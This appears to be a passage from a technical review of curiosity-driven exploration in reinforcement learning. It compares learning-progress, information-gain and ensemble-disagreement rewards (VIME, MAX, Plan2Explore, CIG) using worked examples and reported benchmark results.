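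For model learning, RND has the same weakness as spreading visits evenly over states. Its reward depends on the observation and not on how the agent reached it, so the agent has no particular reason to test Back in rooms 1 to 9.

### Paying for improvement

Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy was to reward improvement in the model's predictions, known as learning progress. In *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*, Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014) describe an early use of this reward on a physical robot, a Sony AIBO dog that explored a playroom. It chose among ready-made behaviours, took 30% of its actions at random and considered only the next step's reward.

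Achiam and Sastry derived a version for neural networks. Ideally, the agent would receive the KL divergence $D(P\,\|\,\hat P)$ between the true transition probabilities and its model, but it does not know $P$. The divergence equals the expected surprisal minus the entropy of $P$, so ignoring the entropy gives the surprisal reward. To obtain learning progress, they compare an older model with a newer one:

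$$D(P\,\|\,\hat P_{\text{old}})=D(P\,\|\,\hat P_{\text{new}})+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\left[\log\frac{\hat P_{\text{new}}(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat P_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s,a)}\right]$$

The first term on the right is never negative, so the second is a lower bound on the old model's error. The agent can estimate this bound from real transitions. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the ratio, with the old model taken from $k$ updates earlier. Once both models assign red a probability of 1/2, the agent gets no reward from the lamp.

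In their 2017 comparison, surprisal nevertheless did better overall. They used five simulated control tasks with rare rewards and four Atari games, with ten runs of each method. Without an intrinsic reward, the median score on every control task was zero. Surprisal did well on all five, while learning progress with $k=1$ succeeded on two. On the easiest task, the model converged so fast that learning progress was zero almost from the start. In the Atari game Freeway, all ten surprisal runs found rewards, compared with eight for learning progress and six with no bonus. Learning progress was the fastest method in BankHeist. On the hardest control task, surprisal roughly matched VIME, a method that approximates information gain. In a speed test, surprisal added about a third as much computing time as VIME did.

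This comparison provides little evidence about how surprisal performs in noisy environments. The control tasks had no randomness, and the only randomness in the Atari games was the number of times each action repeated. None of the tasks had a constant source of unpredictable observations, such as a television showing random images.

### Why progress is hard to measure

A single observation is weak evidence of whether a model has improved. Suppose an update moves the model's probability of red from 7/12 to the correct 1/2. If the next colour is green, the measured progress is $+0.26$ bits, and if it is red, $-0.22$ bits. The true improvement is the average of the two, 0.02 bits. The agent needs about 140 presses to reduce the random error in its average to the size of this improvement, and the model will have changed again by then.

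Measuring progress on the transition the model has just learned from makes the agent seem to improve even when it is only fitting random outcomes. For example, after a lamp shows green, a table of counts always gives green a higher probability than before.

Recent methods therefore train a second network to estimate errors. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) sets the reward to the current prediction error minus the error expected to remain after training. The second network, called the critic, learns this remainder for each state and action. If red is 0 and green is 1, the best single prediction for the lamp is 0.5 and the error is always 0.5. Once the critic learns this, Back stops earning a reward. Setting the remainder to zero gives the plain prediction-error reward, and setting it to the error measured just after an update gives one-step learning progress. Bhaskara and Wang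 argue that the critic can learn faster than the model because it is easier to judge how hard a transition is to predict than to predict it. In their random grid world, the method learned a more accurate model than prediction error, visit counts or RND. They did not test it against ensembles.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) presents Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which measures recent progress with an error network. The network predicts the error that the previous version of the model would have made, and the reward is this prediction minus the current model's error. On the lamp, individual rewards still fluctuate, but they average about zero.

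They tested it on MountainCar, a simulated car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could also freeze the car and receive random observations.

| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
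| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% |

ICM lost most of its coverage. RND also suffered, because random observations that never repeat keep looking unfamiliar. LPM lost least, but its lead over ensemble disagreement is uncertain because there were only five runs and its results varied by about 15 percentage points. Without noise, both ensembles and ICM explored more. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM again did best with noise, reaching 1,340 places when the agent could trigger random photographs. Without noise, a method based on how different observations are from earlier ones did slightly better.

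Rewarding learning progress also usually requires updating the model as the agent explores, which takes computation. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a sequence model could avoid this by adapting its predictions to the history in its input, without changing its weights. They prove that in general MDPs, no reward computed from finitely many of the model's predictions is an unbiased estimate of the information gain. But their approach works for experiments in which an action's outcome does not depend on the current state.

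### People and noisy environments

People can also be drawn to randomness. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed 57 participants who moved through 61 states, each shown as a picture, by choosing one of three disks. Six states formed a path towards three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. At the fourth state, one disk led to a random member of a group of 50 states. Inside the group, two disks led to another random member and the third led back to the path. Participants had to reach a goal five times. In practice, they all reached the same goal every time, but its value differed between participants.

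Participants who had found only the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking. But they searched just as long in later rounds as in earlier ones and kept returning to the random states, whereas an agent seeking information gain would have visited those states less and less. Some participants who had already found the 4-franc goal also explored the random states, although they had nothing further to gain. Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, since at least 75% of participants correctly drew each link on the path afterwards.

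The researchers fitted four learning models that differed only in their intrinsic reward, which was novelty (how rarely the agent had visited a state), surprise, information gain or nothing. The novelty model fitted most participants best, followed by the information gain model. By the last round, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of choices, against 33% by chance. People, like machines, can therefore be attracted to noise, although in people this looked more like a preference for rarely seen pictures than for prediction errors. Modirshanechi and colleagues treat their model, which has about 30 parameters, as a summary of behaviour and do not claim that it describes how people think.

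Hou and colleagues, by contrast, based LPM on a 2021 finding that people monitor their own learning progress. The participants in the newer study were looking for money, and people who explore without seeking a reward may behave differently.

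## Expected information gain in small, countable worlds

Surprisal rewards an agent for everything it fails to predict, and learning progress rewards it only after its model has improved. An agent that keeps a posterior over transition models can calculate how much it expects to learn from each action before taking it. The calculation is exact when the world is small enough for a table of counts.

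### Information about the parameters

The usual measure goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley. As Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, recount, Lindley proposed in 1956 to value an experiment by the mutual information between its result and the unknown parameters. For an exploring agent, the experiment is an action $a$ in a state $s$, the result is the next state $s'$, and the parameters are the true row of transition probabilities, $\theta$. Each result would change the agent's posterior $p(\theta)$, and the measure is the average size of that change:

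$$I(s';\theta)=\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,D\big(p(\theta\mid s')\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio $p(\theta\mid s')/p(\theta)$ equals $\theta_{s'}/\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$. Putting this ratio into the divergence gives a form that is easier to compute:

$$I(s';\theta)=H(\hat P)-\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(\theta)]$$

This is the entropy of the agent's prediction minus the average entropy of the rows it still considers possible. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, give the result for a Dirichlet posterior. If $\nu_i$ is the prior parameter for next state $i$ plus its count, and $\nu$ is the sum of the $\nu_i$, then

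$$I(s';\theta)=\ln\nu-\psi(\nu+1)-\sum_i\frac{\nu_i}{\nu}\big[\ln\nu_i-\psi(\nu_i+1)\big]$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, a standard function close to the logarithm. The result is in nats, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits.

Suppose an agent in the corridor knows that Back leads to one of the two lamp states and starts with a uniform prior over their probabilities. Its prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. If it knew the probabilities, the entropy would be 0.721 bits on average over the prior, so the first press of Back should provide 0.279 bits of information about them.

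### Predicted information gain

A second quantity also goes by the name of information gain. Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, the journal version of their 2011 work, ask how much an action will reduce the model's missing information, the KL divergence between the true rows and the estimated ones. If the true row is $\theta$, and an observation of $s'$ changes the estimate from $\hat P$ to $\hat P^{+s'}$, the reduction is $\sum_j\theta_j\log_2(\hat P^{+s'}_j/\hat P_j)$. The agent doesn't know $\theta$, but its average under the updated posterior is $\hat P^{+s'}$. Substituting this average gives the predicted information gain (PIG):

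$$\text{PIG}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,D\big(\hat P^{+s'}\,\|\,\hat P\big)$$

The first press of Back will move the estimate for whichever colour appears from 1/2 to 2/3. The divergence between those predictions is 0.082 bits, less than a third of the information about the parameters. That fraction shrinks with further presses. The table assumes that the earlier presses split evenly between red and green, and all values are in bits.

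| Earlier presses of Back | Expected surprisal | Information about the parameters | Predicted information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.279 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.0043 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.00007 |

Expected surprisal stays at 1 bit because the lamp is random, but both information measures fall towards zero, so an agent that uses either one eventually stops seeking out the lamp.

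Lindley's measure, the information one more press is expected to give about the parameters, equals the missing information the agent expects in that row. Before any press this is 0.279 bits. One press lowers it to 0.197 bits, and the difference of 0.082 bits is the predicted information gain. This gain is also the mutual information between the outcomes of this press and the next. Ebrahimi and colleagues call it predictive information and prove that it cannot exceed Lindley's measure when the observations are independent given the parameters.

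The information each visit gives about the parameters falls roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of visits, and Sun and colleagues prove an upper bound of $(S-1)/2\nu$ nats for $S$ possible next states. Predicted information gain is the amount by which this information drops from one visit to the next, so it falls roughly as $1/n^2$. For the lamp, information about the parameters adds up without limit, by about one bit each time the number of presses quadruples, as the agent estimates the odds more and more precisely. But the predicted gains can never add up to more than 0.279 bits on average.

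An agent's choice of measure affects how it divides its visits. Suppose it can freely sample two rows, one with two possible outcomes and one with five. If it always picks the row expected to give more information about the parameters, it ends up visiting the five-outcome row four times as often as the other. If it uses predicted information gain, it visits that row twice as often, which minimises the total missing information. With 300 visits, the four-to-one division leaves about 11% more missing information than the two-to-one division.

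Neither measure works well with a poor prior. After ten identical outcomes, Forward still has a predicted gain of 0.0036 bits under a uniform prior over two outcomes, almost as much as the lamp's 0.0043, because the agent cannot yet rule out a rare second outcome. With a prior that favors nearly certain outcomes ($\alpha=0.05$ instead of 1), the predicted gains are 0.0014 bits for Forward and 0.0059 for the lamp, and the agent rightly prefers the lamp.

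### Gains that add up only in advance

After seeing the result, the agent can compute the actual divergence between its new and old posteriors. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) calls this quantity Bayesian surprise, to distinguish it from surprisal. Sun and colleagues point out that, unlike ordinary rewards, its values are not additive.

Suppose the first two presses of Back show red and then green. The first press changes the posterior by 0.279 bits and the second by 0.383, for a total of 0.662. But the final posterior is only 0.180 bits from the original prior, because the second observation mostly cancelled the first. Averaged over all possible pairs of results, the sum of the two gains equals the change from the original prior to the final posterior. An agent can therefore add up expected gains when it plans ahead, but the sum of the gains it has already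 received does not measure how much it knows.

### Why the best single step is not enough

The simplest way to use either measure is to take the action with the largest gain in the current state. This greedy rule would be ideal for an agent with a generative model, which can sample any row at any time, but an online agent must reach a state before it can sample that state's rows.

In the corridor, a greedy agent nearly always picks whichever of the two actions it has tried less often in its current room. Suppose an agent follows exactly that rule and tries Back first in every room. To reach room $k$, it must first reach room $k-1$, press Back there, repeat the whole journey and then press Forward. The number of steps follows the same recurrence as the average for random actions, $T_k=2T_{k-1}+2$, so the agent first reaches room 10 after exactly 2,046 steps. If it tries Forward first, it gets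 there in ten steps but still returns to distant rooms very rarely. An agent that tries Back first takes more than 19,000 steps to test Back ten times in room 9, while an agent that heads straight there each time needs 100.

Little and Sommer plan such walks with value iteration, using predicted information gain as the reward:

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)=\text{PIG}(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q_k(s',a')$$

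The agent starts from $Q_0=\text{PIG}$ and repeats the update ten times with $\gamma=0.95$. It then takes the best action, records the result and plans again. The updates carry a gain in a distant room back through the model to the rooms that lead to it. Ten updates are just enough for an agent at the start of the corridor to take account of an action in room 10.

The plan is still approximate, because it treats gains as constant although each visit shrinks them. Suppose the agent knows all but two kinds of row well. It has never pressed Back in room 10, where the gain is 0.082 bits, and it has pressed Back eight times from each lamp state, where the gain is now 0.006. Walking to room 10 is worth $0.95^{10}\times0.082=0.049$ bits. Pressing Back at the start for all eleven steps appears to be worth 0.051, so the agent stays, although those presses would bring only about 0.038 bits. The estimated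 gain falls as the agent updates its counts, and the agent leaves soon afterwards.

### Three kinds of test world

Little and Sommer compared ways of exploring in 200 randomly generated worlds of each of three kinds:

- Dense Worlds have 10 states and 4 actions, and any action can lead to any state, with probabilities drawn uniformly.
- Mazes have 36 rooms and 4 noisy moves. Thirty transporters in the walls all lead to the same room.
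- 1-2-3 Worlds have 10 states and 3 actions, which lead to one, two or three equally likely states.

The lower benchmark was an agent that took random actions, and the upper benchmark was an "unembodied" agent that could jump to any state before each action. In Dense Worlds, random actions did almost as well as jumping, since any action can take the agent anywhere. The other two kinds of world, especially the mazes, left much more room to improve on random actions.

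The greedy rule beat random actions only in 1-2-3 Worlds. Value iteration over predicted information gain brought the largest improvement in mazes and a moderate one in 1-2-3 Worlds. The agent lost little performance by planning with its own unfinished model, since a version that planned with the true transition probabilities but still had to learn its model from experience did slightly better, and only in mazes. This is encouraging because every online agent has to plan its exploration with a model that is still partly wrong.

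Older methods did worse. Choosing the least-tried action was no better than random in any of the worlds. Steering towards the least-visited states helped in mazes, though far less than planning for information, and was worse than random in the other two kinds of world. A 1995 method by Storck and colleagues, which rewarded the agent for past changes in its model and used Q-learning to choose actions, generally did worse than random, at least at first. The study's preprint shows that Q-learning was the main cause. When Little and Sommer combined Q-learning with predicted information gain, the results were about as poor, but value iteration with Storck's reward matched their own method in mazes.

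They also tried two measures from psychology, the expected change in the most likely outcome's probability and the expected L1 change in the prediction. Value iteration over predicted information gain beat the first in all three kinds of world and the second in 1-2-3 Worlds. It stayed ahead there even when they scored the models by L1 distance, which should have favoured the L1 measure. This is probably because the expected change in the prediction equals the expected improvement towards the truth under KL divergence, but not under L1 distance.

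A score based on missing information favours an agent that tries to reduce it, so the tests on later tasks are better evidence. At several points, Little and Sommer stopped each agent and used its model to plan routes between states and collect randomly placed rewards for 100 steps. Apart from the benchmarks with special access, only value iteration over predicted information gain was in the leading group for both tasks in every kind of world. It even did better than BOSS, an optimistic algorithm based on posterior samples, which had explored by practising navigation to targets it chose for itself.

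Each agent had the exact prior that generated its world, which few real agents have. Little and Sommer report that an agent could also explore Dense Worlds and mazes efficiently by estimating the prior's concentration parameter from experience, but that agent still had the right family of priors. The worlds were also tiny, and the time needed to compute the gain can grow with the square of the number of states.

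### Moves that cannot be undone

In *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration*, Loxley and Sommer (2025) study worlds where a wrong move ends exploration, unlike the corridor, where an agent can always return to the start. Their simplest world has two states and two actions. The agent begins in state 1, where "stay" keeps it in place and "leave" moves it to state 2. It can't return from state 2 because neither action has any effect there.

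In a 20-step run, the greedy agent left state 1 at once and never learned what "stay" does there. It did worse than an agent acting at random, which stayed slightly longer on average. This result was partly due to chance, because both actions had the same expected information gain at first. Loxley (2025) later analyzed the same world in *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* and noted that a greedy agent that happens to try "stay" first gets one sample of it before leaving. That is still a poor result, because the agent could have collected many samples.

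Loxley and Sommer's remedy is a planner that simulates taking each possible action and then following the greedy rule until the time limit. It picks the action with the largest total gain. The agent using this planner chose "stay" six times before it left.

The extra samples mattered on a later task in a version with 98 further states. "Leave" cost 2, "stay" cost 1 per step, and everything in the other states was free. The best policy is to leave at once, for a total cost of 2. An agent with too little data about "stay" expects it to lead elsewhere at a lower total cost, so it chooses "stay" and remains in state 1, for a total discounted cost of 100. Only the planner's model led to the right choice. Even the agent that could jump between states failed, because it spent its steps on the 98 states irrelevant to the task. The planner succeeded narrowly, since with the estimator Loxley and Sommer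 used, six samples of "stay" were just enough and five would have led to the wrong choice.

Loxley proposes a general form for good exploration in such worlds. The agent follows the greedy rule, but for a set time it may not take any action leading directly to a state that restricts its later movements. In the two-state world, the best rule forbids "leave" for the first six steps. In a 4-by-4 grid with a trap in one corner, the agent explored the other 15 squares for 185 of its 200 steps, then entered the trap to learn about it too. Missing information fell from 256 bits to 24.6. In a 5-by-5 maze with three traps, the agent's model after 400 steps was good enough to plan the shortest route from the entrance to the exit, with the moves into the traps still forbidden.

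Loxley argues for optimality separately in each example, mostly by checking that the agent divides its visits almost evenly, but does not prove it in general. In the grid, adding simulated lookahead improved the result slightly, to 24.1 bits, so the rule was not quite optimal there.

Both 2025 methods also assume access to the environment that an online agent lacks. Loxley and Sommer's planner draws its simulated steps from the real environment's transition probabilities, and these steps don't count toward the 20-step limit. Loxley finds the forbidden moves and their time limits by running many trial explorations in the same environment, including ones that end in traps. He also gives the search the number of moves to look for. The results describe good exploration when some moves are irreversible, but an agent with a single life could not use these methods and would need warning of the traps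 from another source, such as a prior learned in similar worlds.

### Making the posterior part of the state

Value iteration misjudges future gains because it holds the counts fixed. An exact planner would allow for the fact that every step changes them. It can do so in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which each state combines the agent's position with its current posterior. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls such a combination a hyperstate. With a table of counts $n$, the equation for the best total information gain is

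$$Q(s,n,a)=g(s,n,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P_n(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',n^+,a')$$

where $g$ is the expected gain, $\hat P_n$ is the prediction from the counts, and $n^+$ is the table with one more observation of $s'$ after $a$ in $s$. Nothing in this equation is unknown. The agent does not know the true transition probabilities, but it knows exactly how likely it considers each outcome and how each would change its posterior. Exploration has become an ordinary planning problem.

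With a task reward in place of $g$, the same construction determines how much exploration is worth. A policy that maximises expected reward in the Bayes-adaptive MDP is called Bayes-optimal. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), information has value under such a policy only for the further reward it makes possible.

The corridor with a possibly locked door between rooms 9 and 10 is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose again that the agent considers open and locked equally likely and knows everything else. Forward in room 10 gives a reward of 1, Back at the start gives $c$, and $\gamma=0.9$. The posterior can take only three forms (undecided, open or locked), so with twelve positions there are at most 36 hyperstates. Staying at the start is worth $10c$. Walking to the door and trying it takes ten steps. If the door is open, the trip is worth 3.49. If it is locked, the agent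 goes back and receives $c$ from then on, which is worth $3.14c$. The trip is worth $1.74+1.57c$ on average, so the agent should make it only if $c$ is below about 0.21. With $c=0.25$, the Bayes-optimal agent never finds out whether the door is open, even though the trip would be worth more than staying if it were.

Problems this small are rare, because the number of possible posteriors grows with every step. Sun and colleagues show that with $A$ actions and $O$ outcomes, the direct recursion takes time proportional to $(AO)^T$ to plan $T$ steps ahead. If any of the corridor's twelve states could follow either action, planning ten steps ahead would require examining $24^{10}$, or about 63 trillion, branches. If the agent knows that only two states can follow each action, ten steps take about a million branches and twenty take about a trillion. Combining histories that lead to the same counts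 saves some work, but Loxley and Sommer describe the number of combined states as still growing exponentially over time.

Sun and colleagues therefore return to the approximation with fixed counts, using information about the parameters as the reward, and prove a bound on its error. If $c_{\min}$ is the smallest total of prior parameters and counts in any row, the approximate values differ from the exact ones by at most a constant times $1/c_{\min}^2$. The gains shrink only as $1/n$, so the relative error tends to zero as long as every state remains reachable from every other. The bound is loose at the beginning, when the counts are small and a bad choice does the most harm. It also holds in worlds with traps, but there it may never tighten, because some counts may stop growing.

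Other planners sample possible futures instead of listing them all. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) describes BAMCP, a 2012 method of this kind, as a direct but computationally demanding approximation of Bayes-adaptive planning. The difficulty remains when states are continuous. Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* that exact planning over beliefs is intractable even for simple systems.

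## Expected information gain with neural network models

An agent that models transitions with a table of counts can compute expected information gain exactly. A neural network can handle environments with far too many states for a table, but its posterior has no simple form. The agent therefore needs a substitute for the posterior, and flaws in the substitute affect where the agent goes.

### Why the posterior is out of reach

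Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of a network that predicts the next state, and $\mathcal D$ for the data so far. When action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, Bayes' rule gives the new posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D,s')=\frac{p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\,p(s'\mid s,a,\theta)}{\int p(s'\mid s,a,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\,d\theta}$$

For one setting of the weights, finding the probability of $s'$ takes a single run of the network. The denominator averages that probability over every possible setting. With a Dirichlet posterior this average is just the posterior mean, but in a network the effect of each weight depends on the others, and the average generally has no closed form. Trying the settings one by one is infeasible, because even a network with four state variables, one action variable and a single layer of 32 units has 324 weights, and ten trial values for each would give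 $10^{324}$ settings.

### VIME and the gain after the event

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, replaced the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\theta;\phi)$, which gives every weight its own independent Gaussian. The parameters $\phi$ are the means and standard deviations. Training maximises the variational lower bound

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\big]-D\big(q(\theta;\phi)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

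The first term is high when networks drawn from $q$ fit the data, and the second penalizes moving away from the prior. The objective is highest when $q$ is as close to the true posterior as independent Gaussians can be, as measured by the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior.

After each real transition, the agent estimates how that transition would change the parameters of $q$ from $\phi$ to $\phi'$, and adds a bonus of $\eta\,D(q(\theta;\phi')\,\|\,q(\theta;\phi))$ to its task reward, where $\eta$ is a scaling factor. A weight whose mean moves by $\Delta\mu$ while its standard deviation $\sigma$ stays the same contributes $\Delta\mu^2/2\sigma^2$ nats. A shift of 0.1 contributes 0.125 nats if the standard deviation is 0.2, but only 0.005 if it is 1. The agent also divides each gain by the median of recent gains, which keeps the typical bonus about the same size throughout training, so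 the size of a bonus depends on how its gain compares with recent ones.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three simulated control tasks that gave a reward only at a distant goal, such as making a two-legged runner move five units forward. Agents that added random noise to their actions almost never reached the goals, and agents rewarded for prediction error also did poorly. VIME reached the goal in most of its runs.

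Independent Gaussians cannot represent correlations between weights, which arise, for example, when the data determine the sum of two weights but not either one. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced the independent Gaussians with a distribution that can represent these correlations and kept the policy learning the same. Exploration became considerably more efficient on all three test tasks, so the quality of the approximate posterior affects exploration in practice.

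VIME has another weakness that a better posterior does not fix. The agent must first come across an informative transition by chance. Its policy then learns to return to that transition, although the model has already learned most of what it can from it. Shyam and colleagues call this over-commitment, because the agent later has to unlearn its tendency to return.

### MAX and the gain before the event

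Their method, MAX (Model-Based Active eXploration), scores a transition before the agent makes it. It approximates the posterior with $M$ networks, each trained on a different sample of the data, and treats them as equally likely. The expected information gain then takes the same form as in a table. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

$$u(s,a)=H\Big(\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}P_k(\cdot\mid s,a)\Big)-\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}H\big(P_k(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

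This quantity is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and computing it doesn't require observing the next state or calculating a new posterior. If two networks predict different outcomes for Forward, each with certainty, the divergence is 1 bit. If both give the lamp a 0.5 probability of being red, it is zero. If one gives red a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, it is 0.03 bits.

When states are lists of real numbers, each network usually predicts a Gaussian, and the entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no closed form. MAX therefore uses a different entropy, the quadratic Rényi entropy $H_2(p)=-\ln\int p(x)^2dx$. Squaring a sum of Gaussians gives products of pairs, and each product has a known integral. The resulting score is the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

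$$u(s,a)=H_2\Big(\frac1M\sum_k\mathcal N_k\Big)-\frac1M\sum_k H_2(\mathcal N_k)$$

For two equally weighted one-dimensional Gaussian predictions with the same variance $v$ and means that differ by $\Delta$, the Jensen–Rényi divergence of order 2 is $\ln2-\ln(1+e^{-\Delta^2/4v})$. This is zero when the means agree, 0.12 when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.68 when they are four apart. It cannot exceed $\ln 2$, because an observation can at most reveal which of the two models produced it.

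The first test was a chain of 50 states with the effects of the two actions swapped in about half of them. MAX had tried every transition after about 15 episodes, while two agents that learned action values had tried 40% after 60. Those agents were also pursuing a task reward, so this comparison overstates MAX's advantage. A better comparison comes from a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, where another method used the same divergence as its reward but learned only from real experience. Because MAX planned ahead inside its model, it reached the far end within 40 episodes, when the other method was only about halfway. But none of the methods learned a model accurate enough to plan a task in this maze.

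### Variance in place of entropy

A simpler score leaves out entropies altogether. In the method of Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, each network outputs one prediction $\mu_k(s,a)$, and the reward is the variance of these predictions around their average $\bar\mu$:

$$r(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}\|\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\|^2$$

This reward should approach zero on pure noise, because a network that minimises squared error learns to predict the average outcome. If red is 0 and green is 1, then after $n$ presses of Back, networks trained on different resamples of the data all predict about 0.5, with a variance of about $0.25/n$. After 100 presses, this disagreement is about 0.0025 and still falling, while the squared prediction error stays at 0.25.

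To check this, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta compared prediction error with disagreement among five networks on images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. Disagreement outperformed prediction error in Burda and colleagues' television maze, and the two were about equal when the television was removed. In Atari games with randomly repeated actions, five separate networks did better than a single network with some units randomly switched off to estimate uncertainty.

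Because the reward does not depend on the next state, a policy can also improve by following the reward's gradient, without trial and error. A real robot arm trained this way for 700 interactions touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent rewarded for prediction error. That agent also used a less efficient learning method, so the test does not isolate the effect of the reward.

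### Plan2Explore

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, combined disagreement with planning from images. Their agent, Plan2Explore, repeats four steps:

1. It trains a world model of the Dreamer type on all its data.
2. It trains five small networks to predict the features of the next image from the model's current latent state and the action.
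3. It trains an exploration policy on rollouts inside the world model, with the variance of the five predictions as the reward.
4. It runs this policy in the real environment and adds the results to its data.

Sekar and colleagues relate the variance of the networks' predicted means to information gain. They assume that each network predicts a Gaussian with a fixed variance. The average entropy of the predictions is then constant, so information gain depends only on the entropy of the mixture, which grows as the means move apart. The variance of the means is a convenient proxy for that entropy.

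A drawback of the assumption is that the agent seeks information only about averages. Suppose the lamp could also show amber, with a value of 0.5. One model predicts amber every time, and another predicts red or green with equal probability. A single press of Back would reveal which model is right, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1 bit. But both models predict an average of 0.5, so their disagreement is zero.

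The main test had 20 simulated control tasks. After exploring without rewards for 3.5 million steps, the agent received a reward function and learned the task entirely inside its world model. Plan2Explore's average score was 564, compared with 489 for an agent that explored by prediction error and 342 for one that explored with random actions. A Dreamer agent that received rewards from the start averaged 695. Plan2Explore had the best score of the reward-free agents on only ten of the 20 tasks. The prediction-error agent beat it on eight tasks, and the random agent on four. On the hardest version of a task in which a robot finger turns an object, the random agent scored 464 and Plan2Explore scored 271.

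Planning ahead again mattered a lot. The full version of Plan2Explore scored 784 on running with a simulated cheetah, while a version that could plan only one step beyond its recorded experience scored 9. Exploring without a task also helped. Plan2Explore could use its model to make the cheetah run backward and do flips, while a Dreamer agent that had collected data only while learning to run forward could not.

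### Paying for each gap only once

The five networks do not change during an imagined rollout, so each step is rewarded as if the agent had learned nothing from the earlier steps. If the agent probes the same gap in its knowledge 15 times in one rollout, it receives the full reward 15 times. Shyam and colleagues saw this in their chain, where the agent planned to loop between pairs of uncertain states. Value iteration over predicted information gain has the same flaw in the tabular setting.

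Conditional Information Gain, introduced in May 2026 in *CIG*, corrects for this within each rollout. The derivation starts from the information that a whole rollout of $T$ states would give about the model. By the chain rule of mutual information, this total is a sum over steps:

$$I(\theta;s_{1:T}\mid\mathcal D)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(\theta;s_t\mid s_{<t},\mathcal D)$$

Each term counts only the information that step $t$ adds beyond the data and the earlier steps $s_{<t}$. To compute it, the method replaces the posterior with $M$ equally likely networks, whose predictions all have the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ latent dimensions. As in Plan2Explore, only the entropy of the mixture of these predictions then matters. That entropy has no closed form, but it is at most the entropy of a single Gaussian with the same covariance, which is half the log-determinant of the covariance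 plus a constant.

The difficulty is in the part of this covariance that comes from disagreement between the networks. Let $\delta_k^{(t)}$ be the difference between network $k$'s prediction at step $t$ and the average prediction, and concatenate these differences over all steps into one vector per network. The $M$ vectors sum to zero, so they span at most $M-1$ directions. A 15-step rollout with 200 latent dimensions has 3,000 coordinates, but five networks can disagree along only four directions. We can learn from the rollout only which of the five networks is right, which is at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information. A single step may provide all of this information, leaving nothing to reward in the other 14.

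The remedy is called the trace reduction. It summarises the relation between any two steps $j$ and $t$ in a single number:

$$K_{jt}=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}\delta_k^{(j)}\cdot\delta_k^{(t)}$$

The diagonal entry $K_{tt}$ is the ordinary disagreement at step $t$. An off-diagonal entry is large when the same networks deviate in the same latent directions at both steps. The matrix $K$ can have up to $\min(T,(M-1)d)$ independent directions, so each of the 15 steps can add one.

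The agent maximises $\log\det(K+\sigma^2d\,I)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A standard factorisation splits this exactly into one reward per step:

$$r_t=\log\Big(K_{tt}+\sigma^2d-\mathbf k_t^\top\big(K_{<t}+\sigma^2d\,I\big)^{-1}\mathbf k_t\Big)$$

Here $K_{<t}$ is the part of $K$ for the steps before $t$, and $\mathbf k_t$ lists the entries that link step $t$ to them. The subtracted term is the part of the disagreement that the earlier steps already probe. The term $\sigma^2d$ is a noise floor, which the agent estimates from the errors of the average prediction.

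### A rollout of two steps

Suppose there are two networks and two latent dimensions, with $\sigma^2=0.5$, so that $\sigma^2d=1$. At the first step the networks deviate from their average by $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, which gives $K_{11}=4$ and a reward of $\ln5=1.61$. The agent can then do one of two things:

- It can probe the same gap again. The deviations are the same, so $K_{22}=4$ and $K_{12}=4$. The second reward is $\ln(5-16/5)=0.59$, and the total is 2.20.
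- It can probe a smaller gap in the other dimension, with deviations of $(0,1.5)$ and $(0,-1.5)$. Now $K_{22}=2.25$ and $K_{12}=0$. The second reward is $\ln3.25=1.18$, and the total is 2.79.

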